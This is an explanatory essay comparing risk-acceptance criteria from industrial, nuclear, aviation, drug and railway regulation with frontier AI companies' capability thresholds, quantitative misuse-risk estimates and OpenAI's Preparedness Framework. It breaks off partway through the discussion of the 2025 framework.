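# How AI companies decide that a model's risk is acceptable

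## What are the ways to decide that a risk is acceptable?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models publish policies, called *safety frameworks*, on when they may train a model, use it inside the company or release it. These frameworks cover severe harms, such as a model helping someone to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and the safeguards the company will use against them. Safeguards seldom remove a danger altogether, so someone at the company has to judge whether to accept the *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains once the safeguards are working. The rule behind that judgement is a *risk acceptance criterion*. Few frameworks state theirs outright, even though two companies with different criteria could agree on every fact about a model and still reach opposite decisions about its release.

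Companies tend to make this decision late, after they have paid to build the model. Suppose staff test a finished model and find that it gives a novice some real help in growing a dangerous virus. They add filters that block most such requests, but some still get through. Holding the model back costs revenue and deprives users of whatever good it would do. Releasing it exposes people who never agreed to the risk and may never use the product. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a company making this choice necessarily accepts some level of risk, meaning some combination of the likelihood of a harm and its severity. Their example is a release that causes a 0.01% increase in the risk of a malicious actor acquiring a biological weapon.

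A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced ones, so which models count changes as models improve. Anthropic published the first safety framework for such models in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and many of them published frameworks over the following year. Koessler and colleagues reviewed the policies in 2024 and found that companies mostly defined their thresholds by what a model can do (*capability thresholds*). They found no clear limit on how likely and how severe a harm the companies would accept.

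Mine owners, aircraft makers, drug regulators and tram builders had to decide whether risks were acceptable long before AI companies did, and between them they have settled on a few methods.

### Fixed limits

A *fixed risk limit* is a level of probability and harm that an activity may not exceed, regardless of its benefits or the cost of compliance. Some of the best-known figures come from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, published in 2001 and still presented in 2024 as the account of how it reaches decisions. HSE sets the limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who bear a risk that others impose on them. For either group, HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable and would not usually press for further reductions.

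A limit of this kind is based on fairness. HSE describes the premise as every individual having an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. No benefit to other people, however large, can override that right, so the decision does not weigh benefits.

Limits on the risk to a single person are of little use for judging the risk of disasters. A chemical works might add only a tiny risk to the life of each neighbour and still be capable of killing hundreds of them in one night. HSE therefore has a separate limit for major industrial sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament debated their risks, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limit may not apply to a burst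 dam or a crush in a sports stadium, which suggests that it would not carry over well to software.

Nuclear regulation has a stricter version. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) sets two levels for the yearly risk that an accident at a site kills 100 people or more, immediately or eventually. A risk above 1 in 100,000 is unacceptable, and the objective is 1 in 10 million.

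Aviation sets the lowest probability limits of all. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, classes a failure as catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), each such failure condition should have an average probability on the order of 1 in a billion per flight hour or less. Regulators derived this figure from past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems, so those failures caused about one serious accident in 10 million flight hours. The regulators then guessed, for convenience, that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided that rate equally among them to get 1 in a billion.

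In practice these limits are less strict than they look. HSE calls its figures guidelines and concedes that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, 1 in 15,000 in mining and 1 in 21,000 in construction, all less than a tenth of the limit for workers. FAA uses calculated probabilities to supplement engineering judgement, and generally does not accept them alone as proof. ONR describes nearly all its numerical targets as guidance for inspectors, apart from the legal limits on radiation doses. It even tolerates some risks in the unacceptable region. Some old British nuclear waste stores pose such risks, but they cannot be switched off, and emptying them temporarily raises the risk further. ONR judges these cases individually.

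One objection to fixed limits, recorded by HSE, is that they push assessors towards unrealistic worst cases, which alarm the public and waste money. A second objection matters more for AI. Anyone who applies a numerical limit needs a probability to compare with it, and for some dangers no credible one exists. ONR judges security against sabotage and theft qualitatively instead of using its risk framework, reasoning that an "intelligent adversary" acts in a deliberate and planned way that does not lend itself to numerical estimates. Much of what AI companies worry about is deliberate misuse, which is hard to estimate for the same reason. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and recommend that, for now, numerical limits inform decisions but not determine them.

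### As low as reasonably practicable

British law took a different approach, which began with a death in a coal mine. A timberman died when part of the side of a roadway fell. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure, and the owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been "reasonably practicable". The National Coal Board failed to prove this. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the case by the legal charity CASCAIDr, it hurt the Board's case that more than half of the roads already had artificial supports and that the employer's officials had never considered whether this one could have them too.

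Lord Justice Asquith's lasting definition in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) requires the owner to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner may leave the risk in place only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The court added that cost carries less weight the greater the risk. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020), guidance from UKOPA, the British trade association for operators of high-pressure pipelines, still cites that passage.

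This led to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), the duty to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The burden of proof is on the operator that creates the risk, not the regulator, so the operator has to show that a safeguard is not worthwhile.

HSE built its wider scheme around this duty. It draws the scheme as a triangle with three regions, with risk increasing from bottom to top.

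- In the *unacceptable* region at the top, HSE rules an activity out whatever its benefits, unless the operator can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to carry on.
- In the *tolerable* region in the middle, people put up with the risk for the sake of jobs, electricity or convenience, on condition that somebody has assessed it properly, keeps it as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it from time to time.
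- In the *broadly acceptable* region at the bottom, the risk is comparable to those that people ignore in daily life.

To tolerate a risk is to live with it for now, keep it under review and reduce it further when possible, and ONR insists that this is different from finding the risk acceptable. Being in the middle region does not by itself satisfy the law, because the duty to reduce risk applies at every level of the triangle. No statute requires anyone to reach the tolerable or the broadly acceptable region as such. Regulators use the regions to decide where to focus their attention.

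How much is grossly more? HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* offers two easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously is not. For the cases in between, HSE converts both sides into money. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis a firm adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP it must adopt the measure unless the costs exceed the benefits by a wide margin. A draft summary of HSE's position, UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), puts this as a formula in which DF is the "disproportion factor". A firm may leave a measure out if

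cost ÷ benefit > DF

Take a chemical plant where an accident could kill 50 people. The operator puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 a year, which is inside HSE's limit for accidents of that size. A new shut-off system would cost £1 million and would halve the chance, to 1 in 20,000, over the 40 years that the plant has left to run. The expected number of deaths prevented is

50 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 40 = 0.1

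The operator next needs a value for preventing one death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, and twice that for deaths from cancer. The £1 million figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. At a value of £2 million, and without discounting future years, the benefit of the shut-off system is 0.1 × £2 million, or £200,000, which makes the ratio of cost to benefit 5.

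An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the system because it costs five times what its benefit is worth. Under ALARP, the decision depends on the disproportion factor. If the factor is 10, the operator must be willing to spend up to £2 million to prevent the 0.1 deaths, so it must install the system. If the factor is 3, the limit is £600,000 and the operator may leave the system out.

The courts have not given a figure for the factor, and HSE has declined to write a formula for it. Inspectors use rules of thumb that go back to HSE's evidence at the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. By those rules, the operator could omit the shut-off system if only its own staff were at risk, but would probably have to install it if the 50 people were neighbours living with a high risk. The result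 also depends on uncertain inputs. A tenfold error in the estimated frequency of the accident would change the ratio from 5 to 0.5 or 50. At 0.5 the operator would have to install the system under either factor, and at 50 it could omit it under either. HSE therefore expects firms to vary their assumptions, particularly when they use the arithmetic to argue against a safeguard, and it does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument.

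HSE excludes a firm's ability to afford a measure from the assessment so that all firms face the same standard. Lost productivity counts as a cost if it results directly from the measure.

Usually nobody does this arithmetic. Inspectors instead compare what a firm has done with "good practice", the standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law, and expect the firm to match them. HSE says that a high level of control does not become compulsory just because some employers have adopted it. A new technology may have no relevant good practice, in which case HSE compares risk with sacrifice directly. Developers of frontier models are largely in that position, because they have been building safeguards against biological misuse for only a few years and no regulator has had decades to decide which ones every developer should have.

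A bigger gap in ALARP is that it determines whether an operator must add another safeguard, but not whether the activity should go ahead at all. An operator who has installed every safeguard whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to its benefit passes the test, even if the remaining danger is terrible. HSE notes that no criterion based on comparing costs and benefits sets an upper limit on risk, which is why its triangle has a top region.

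### Weighing benefits against risk

The benefits of the activity itself play little part in ALARP. The calculations above, for example, leave out how useful the plant's chemicals are. Benefits are central to *benefit-risk weighing*, in which a decision maker accepts a risk when the expected benefits outweigh the expected harm.

Drug approval is the standard example of weighing benefits against risks. In the United States, a manufacturer must show that a drug is safe and effective for its intended use before selling it. Since every drug has side effects, the Food and Drug Administration considers a drug safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients it is meant for. The agency's reviewers consider how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist, how good the evidence of benefit is, and whether doctors can manage the harms. They may accept a side effect in a cancer drug that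 they would not accept in a headache pill.

Natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis, is an example of this criterion. The agency approved it in November 2004. Three months later the manufacturers suspended sales because patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. Researchers then estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 1,000 over about 18 months of treatment. Patients with an aggressive, disabling disease wanted the drug back, and the agency judged that for them the benefit outweighed the risk. In June 2006 it allowed sales to resume under a programme of restricted distribution and monitoring. A risk of death on that scale is around or above the level that HSE would call unacceptable for someone living near a factory. The two regulators can consistently reach different judgements because the patient, unlike the factory's neighbour, gets the benefit along with the risk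 and can refuse both.

Drug regulators' practice of weighing benefits against harms is hard to apply to AI. A model's users and the company that sells it get most of the benefits, but an epidemic engineered with the model's help could harm anyone. Drug regulators also have clinical trials, which measure benefit and harm in the same patients at a known dose, and they don't profit from the drugs they assess. An AI company that releases a model because of its benefits estimates both the benefits and the harms itself, with much less evidence and a financial interest in the result.

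Benefit-risk weighing also sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough expected benefit will justify any risk. A medicine's benefits are limited by the harm the disease does to people. AI developers often expect benefits with no obvious limit, such as cures for most diseases or much faster scientific progress, and a decision maker who believes in them will judge very large risks acceptable by this method. HSE objects that society regards some risks as unacceptable because harm is too likely, or because the consequences are too extreme to accept however unlikely they are.

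### At least as good as what exists

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good") to judge risk without deciding how many deaths are acceptable. Global Railway Review describes it as comparing a new system with an equivalent reference system. If the public already tolerates the risk of the trams in Lyon, a new tram line that is no more dangerous overall should be acceptable too.

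The rule is law in France, under the slightly different name GAME (*globalement au moins équivalent*, "overall at least equivalent"). According to STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, a 2003 decree introduced it for urban guided transport. The present version is in a 2017 decree. The builder of a new system must at least match the existing overall level of safety for passengers, staff and third parties, or the level of systems that do a comparable job. The builder must also account for advances in engineering practice and what operators have learned from the older systems, so matching a tram from 1990 is not enough.

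STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) focuses mostly on preventing builders from choosing a convenient baseline for comparison. The reference system must have a good operating record, state inspectors must accept it, and the builder must identify every difference between it and the new system. Safety must be at least equivalent overall, so a builder may make up for a weakness in one device with a strength in another, but may not offset a higher risk of derailment or fire, which can kill many people at once, with fewer accidents to single pedestrians.

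A new tram line draws travellers off the roads, where they are more likely to die, so even a rather dangerous tram could save lives on balance. STRMTG forbids builders to count this benefit, on the grounds that doing so would inevitably make future systems less safe. In Britain, HSE similarly says that a railway operator need not consider whether higher fares would push passengers into their cars, because the operator does not control that choice and the government is the proper body to consider it. Both regulators limit the comparison to what the operator itself builds and runs, even where counting road deaths too might change the result.

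When a system is the first of its kind, there may be nothing to compare it with. France extended the rule to automated road vehicles, and STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) covers the case where no comparable system exists. The developer may then establish the level of safety through a specific safety study, which means analysing the risk directly.

In AI, the comparison usually distinguishes *absolute risk*, the total risk a model poses regardless of what other models exist, from *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to a stated baseline. The baseline might be a search engine and a textbook, or a competitor's model that is already on sale. Unlike the French tram builder, an AI company can choose the baseline without an inspector's approval.

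### How regulators mix the criteria

Hardly any regime uses only one of these rules. HSE's triangle combines a right to protection, which governs the top, with a comparison of costs and benefits, which matters most further down, and the idea that operators should use state-of-the-art controls, which applies throughout. That last idea would be unworkable on its own, and HSE gives the example of a maker of wooden furniture who would have to keep the workshop as clean as a medicine factory. Koessler and colleagues also mention state-of-the-art controls, which they call "best available technology", and the consent of the people at risk.

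A risk must be within the limit before its costs and benefits are weighed. The chemical plant's operator could argue about the price of the shut-off system only because the plant was already inside the limit. If the estimate had been 1 in 2,000 a year, the plant would have exceeded HSE's limit for accidents that kill 50, and no ratio of cost to benefit would have excused it. The operator would have had to get the risk below 1 in 5,000 a year or stop, and could have argued about gross disproportion only after that. Occasionally, the risk can't be reduced enough. In 1967, Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that passes readily into the air, because the authorities knew of no control that they could trust to work in practice.

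Other regimes also mix methods. American aircraft designers have to meet the figure of 1 in a billion and also a rule with no number, that no single failure may be catastrophic. They must assume that single failures will happen, however improbable, which guards against mistakes in the probability calculations. When the Food and Drug Administration weighed natalizumab, it compared the drug with existing treatments and also demanded precautions, much as an ALARP regulator would. Public feeling sometimes overrides all of these methods. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure centres, although the historic risk of death was low and regulators normally reserve licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants.

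Since everyone mixes these criteria, finding a limit or a phrase about weighing benefits against risks in a document is little evidence of which one decides. The deciding criterion is the one that prevails when they conflict, such as when an activity exceeds the limit but has huge benefits. A British chemical works should stop such an activity unless there are exceptional reasons not to. An old nuclear waste store that exceeds the limit can't simply stop, so the regulator chooses the least bad option.

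### Telling the criteria apart in a policy

Each criterion leaves traces in the wording of a policy, and each obliges the decision maker to estimate something different.

| Criterion | Typical wording | What someone has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk limit | "must not exceed", "intolerable", "regardless of benefits"; a stated probability of a stated harm | The total residual risk |
| ALARP | "as low as reasonably practicable", "all reasonable measures", "grossly disproportionate" | The cost of each further safeguard and the risk it would remove |
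| Benefit-risk weighing | "benefits outweigh the risks", "on balance", "justified by" | The expected benefits and the expected harm |
| Comparison with what exists | "no less safe than", "does not significantly increase", "beyond existing tools", "marginal" | The baseline, and the distance from it |

In its 2018 AI principles, which Koessler and colleagues quote, Google promised to proceed with risky applications only where "we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". This is a form of benefit-risk weighing. The word "substantially" favours safety, much as gross disproportion does, but without a factor such as 3 or 10 to specify by how much. The words "we believe" leave the judgement to Google. Koessler and colleagues count the sentence as a very vague risk threshold, and much would depend on how Google put it into practice.

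Other words that look like criteria, such as "acceptable", "adequate", "sufficient" and "appropriate", show only that somebody has made a judgement, not how they made it. The promise that companies made in Seoul uses both kinds of word when it refers to severe risks that, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". "Intolerable" suggests a fixed limit, but "adequately" leaves the criterion to the company. A company could call its mitigations adequate because they bring the risk under a number, because anything more would cost too much, because the model is so useful, or because a rival's model is no safer. "Minimise" is similarly vague. Unless the policy also states when the company may stop minimising, the word could mean anything from ALARP to a general intention to reduce risk.

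The wording that AI companies use most, a description of something dangerous that a model can do, is also the hardest to classify, because it contains no probability or benefit and often no baseline. Readers can classify such a policy by looking at what it requires the safeguards to achieve before the company may go ahead with the model.

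## Is a capability threshold a limit on risk?

A typical capability threshold describes a model that could help someone with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon. The company tests each new model for that ability and must strengthen its safeguards if it finds it. Crossing the threshold doesn't rule out a release, even though the threshold looks like a fixed limit because it is written in advance and doesn't mention benefits or costs. The risk acceptance criterion is in a later clause, on when the safeguards are good enough.

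The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, distinguishes two thresholds in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could lead to extreme harm without safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold determines whether the company can safely release the model with its safeguards in place. The capability thresholds can be fairly concrete, such as "PhD level proficiency in biology", but the deployment wording that the Forum quotes is much looser. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk in one framework, "appropriately mitigate" it in another and "effectively reduce" potential harms in a third.

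*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model exceeds it. Two biologists might well agree on how capable a model is in biology, but they would have little basis for deciding whether its safeguards were "sufficient".

Koessler and colleagues count a capability threshold as a type of risk acceptance criterion, since a company may go ahead with any model below it. Whoever sets the threshold therefore accepts the risk from every such model, usually without saying how large that risk is.

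### From capability to risk

The risk from misuse depends on more than what the model can do. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply how often people start an attack by the chance that it succeeds and the harm it does. If the model changes only the chance of success, the harm it adds is

added harm per year = attempts per year × increase in chance of success × harm per success

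Suppose, using invented numbers, that a group trying to release a dangerous virus succeeds 0.1% of the time, and that a new model raises this to 0.5%. If there are 10 attempts a year, the model adds 10 × 0.004 = 0.04 expected successes a year, or one every 25 years. If there are 100 attempts, it adds 0.4, or one every two and a half years. The added risk is ten times greater in the second case, but the company's tests would give the same result in both, because they measure the model's capability and not the number of people who want to misuse it.

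If the company adds filters that keep the model's help from nine groups in ten, the added risk falls to 0.004 successes a year with 10 attempts and 0.04 with 100. A regulator with a fixed limit of 0.01 would allow the release in the first case and forbid it in the second, although the model crossed the same capability threshold and had the same filters in both.

A model can also change the number of attempts. If its reputation led another 10 groups to try, and all 20 had its help, expected successes would rise from 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 a year to 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. The model would add 0.09 expected successes a year, more than twice the 0.04 it added when only the original 10 groups tried.

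The chance of success is itself a product of several chances, because an attacker has to get through every stage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. In the example, a group might have a one in five chance of planning its attack successfully and a one in 200 chance of getting through all the remaining stages, which gives the overall 0.1%. A model that made successful planning certain would raise this to 0.5%, but it couldn't raise it further unless it also helped with the laboratory work or the release. Most existing tests concentrate on the informational stages, and Anterola and colleagues report that there are no agreed tests of how much AI helps with preparing the agent as a weapon and spreading it. They also warn that multiplying the chances can understate the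 risk, since attackers who can't obtain a virus one way may try another.

Risk also depends on how a company releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that the public can use over the internet. The factor is lower if the company vets its users. It can be above 1 if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safety training. The same model, with the same abilities, can therefore be above or below a risk limit depending on how it is released.

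### How companies choose their thresholds

According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members choose thresholds by starting from a disaster and working back to the ways a model could contribute, or by starting from an ability and working forward to its misuse. They use expert workshops, forecasting studies and tabletop exercises to do this. They look for dangers that a model would make worse than existing tools do, that could harm many people or cause tens of billions of dollars of damage, that have a credible pathway, and that could be sudden or irreversible. The Forum says that a credible risk may still be improbable, and that the industry's risk estimates are mostly qualitative, with any numbers often coming from expert opinion rather than historical data.

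Capability thresholds tend to describe what could happen but not how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues noted this in 2024, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that it is still the case. As a result, a threshold can be too lax, or too strict if few people would misuse the capability or society is well defended against them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety policies, gives one policy 9% for risk modelling and recommends an explicit estimate of the probability and magnitude of each danger.

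Ziosi and colleagues identify two other gaps. Companies often leave out a safety margin, an allowance for tests that underestimate a model or safeguards that people get around. They also judge biology, cyberattacks and other dangers separately, usually without a rule for the total. A company could find each of five risks acceptable without considering whether it would accept all five together. American regulators of rocket launches also used to set separate limits, of 30 in a million each, for debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is about the same total.

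### Working back from a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues propose setting capability thresholds based on a limit on risk. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then model how an ability could lead to harm, and set the threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the limit. Staff would still test for the ability, which they can measure much more reliably than the risk, but the limit on risk would justify where the threshold is set. Nuclear regulators in the United States use their safety goals in a similar way, to judge whether existing power plants need new protections.

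In the invented example, a limit of 0.01 added successes a year would allow a model to raise each attempt's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% if there were 10 attempts a year. If there were 100, the model could raise it only to 0.11%. The capability threshold therefore changes with conditions such as the number of attempts, even if nobody's view of acceptable risk has changed.

Limits in deaths or dollars let a company treat biological and cyber risks consistently, whereas separate capability thresholds may permit far more risk in one area than in another. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide, once a model is finished, that whatever risk it poses is acceptable. And the company can choose whichever safeguards work best, so the policy doesn't lock in today's methods.

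However, Koessler and colleagues consider the estimates too unreliable to determine the decision. There have been few incidents to learn from, and rare disasters are hard to predict in any field. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and how. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates, so the motivated reasoning would move from setting the limit to estimating the risk. As one remedy, they suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

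For now, they propose that a breach of the limit lead to something milder than a ban, such as more testing or a report to the board or regulator. They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability brings substantial benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. The exception for benefits is a large concession, because it lets a company weigh benefits against risk.

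### Proposed numbers

Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit under which the likelihood of criminals using a model to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points, but they don't give values for X and Y. Regulators elsewhere have set such values by looking at the risks people already take, by weighing costs and benefits or, most often, by copying another industry.

Copying a risk limit from another industry would not settle what the limit for AI should be, because industries' limits differ. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, one British limit for transporting dangerous substances is a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion, 100,000 times stricter. To weigh risks against benefits, shipping regulators used aviation's record to work out how much benefit should justify one expected death, with airline revenue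 as the measure of benefit. The same method would miss much of the benefit of AI, such as scientific advances that never appear in a company's revenue.

Anterola and colleagues do use a number, $1 billion, as a reference point for the harm a model adds through cyberattacks in a year. They borrow it from American state laws, which count damage above that amount as catastrophic. Starting from existing cybercrime damage, which they put at about $500 billion a year, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 tries. To keep the added harm under $1 billion, the company would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what public release would give them.

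The $67.9 billion isn't quite comparable to the limit in the statutes, because it is a yearly total and the statutes refer to a single incident. About 73% of it comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, mostly in small amounts. The calculation also doesn't account for defenders using the same model, and Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves as illustrations.

The proposed rule also relies on a capability threshold rather than the dollar figure. It would require stronger safeguards as soon as a model can complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed amount of computation. The amount matters because models do better with more computation, so a test that allows too little could pass a model that would be dangerous in the hands of an attacker with more. This threshold is clearer than most, and outsiders could check it,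 but it still doesn't specify an acceptable level of risk.

Setting a capability threshold also involves choosing how severe a harm it should refer to. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), concludes that the ability to enable a grid attack causing $100 billion in damage is a poor trigger for costly safeguards. A model that let less skilled attackers do that much damage would probably pose worse dangers in other areas, and fear of retaliation seems to restrain the states that may already be able to do it. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear easier and may make a more useful threshold. That figure gives the severity of an attack but not its probability, so it can help set a capability threshold but can't serve as a risk limit on its own.

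GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* mentions a 10% increase in damage as one possible threshold for cybercrime in general, but stresses that the right threshold is unclear. Ten percent of a $500 billion baseline is $50 billion a year, which is 50 times the reference point that Anterola and colleagues use.

### Can anyone estimate the risk well enough?

The main objection to all these numbers is that nobody can estimate AI risk well enough to apply them, though researchers have begun to try. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models how AI could help attackers build data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, and notes that few published models explain how cyber abilities might cause harm. As recently as September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, from a workshop on the subject, described a "critical need" for quantitative methods.

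*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed attempts so far, gives the objection considerable support. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, estimating the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. AI models simulating experts provided estimates on a larger scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of the time increased the expected losses.

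The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance of success. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a quantity has no upper limit. Their estimates of the increase in total risk were also far higher than those of the simulated experts, in places more than ten times as high. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

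But these uncertainties remain when a company uses a capability threshold instead. In the invented example, someone who can't tell whether there will be 10 attempts or 100 can't tell whether a filter that stops nine groups in ten is enough. A company that calls the filter sufficient and releases the model is acting as though it knew how many attempts to expect. Murray and colleagues argue that without measuring the risk, nobody can say how much the safeguards reduce it or justify calling them sufficient. A capability threshold relies on an unstated estimate of risk, which outsiders can't correct because they can't see it.

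A defender of capability thresholds could reply that a hidden judgement by sensible people is safer than a bad number that everyone trusts. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can create false precision, and a company under pressure could adjust its inputs until it got the result it wanted. The case for publishing numbers anyway is that other people can find the mistakes. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime losses and none appears, the modellers know something is wrong, whereas a prediction that losses will rise "significantly" is hard to refute.

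This works better for cybercrime than for biology. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI systems that enable an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and that help them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. That implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). These estimates would take a long time to check against experience, because ten years without such an epidemic would have a probability of about 90% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower one. Anterola and colleagues considered the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical threshold.

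Even so, the further an estimate is from the limit, the less accurate it has to be. The 0.85 percentage point increase in GovAI's estimate is 850 times ONR's unacceptable level of 1 in 100,000 a year for a nuclear accident that kills 100 or more people. The comparison is loose, because ONR's level applies to one site and GovAI's estimate applies to AI systems in general. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the true increase would still exceed ONR's level.

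Existing cybercrime causes an estimated $100 billion to $1 trillion of damage a year (90% confidence range). Anterola and colleagues find that publicly releasing a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion of expected harm wherever in that range the true figure lies. Their central estimate for release to vetted customers only is below $1 billion, but it approaches that amount if existing damage is near the top of the range, and it depends on their assumption about how well the vetting works. A rough estimate may be enough to rule out public release, but not to show that restricted release is safe.

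## What does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treat as safe enough?

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework. The 2023 version set a ceiling on how dangerous a released model could be with its safeguards in place. In 2025 OpenAI replaced the ceiling with a requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, without saying how much risk could remain.

### The 2023 ceiling

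Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), staff rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. They did this twice, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards, called the "post-mitigation" score, was medium or below in every area. It could continue developing a model only if that score was high or below.

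The limit looked fixed. OpenAI wrote it in advance, applied it to the risk that remained after safeguards, and made no exception for a very useful model, an expensive safeguard or a rival's release. The company also described each risk level, so readers could see roughly what it would accept. A model with a medium score for weapons could help experts make a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model with a high score could give that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI was willing to release a model that helped only experts, partly because they already had significant skills and knowledge.

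But the levels described abilities, so the ceiling, like other capability thresholds, didn't limit how likely a disaster could be. OpenAI called the levels "speculative". Some safeguards were also hard to score. OpenAI thought restricting a model to trusted parties might lower its score to medium, but it planned to measure the score by repeating its capability tests on the safeguarded model, and those tests can't show whether a customer deserves trust. OpenAI dropped this method in 2025 because it considered the method flawed.

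The ceiling seems never to have stopped a release. When OpenAI replaced it, the company had not yet tested a model that, even without safeguards, could pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI expected to build such models soon, so it dropped the ceiling shortly before it would have begun to matter.

### Which risks count

The 2023 version of the framework already allowed OpenAI to release a model that scored high before safeguards, as long as the safeguards brought it down to medium. The revised version changed how much the safeguards had to achieve. Fortune (2025) made the change sound larger by reporting that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk, would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger.

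OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 2025) applies its test only to dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, and it must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

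The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which is AI's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and put nuclear and radiological weapons on a list for further research.

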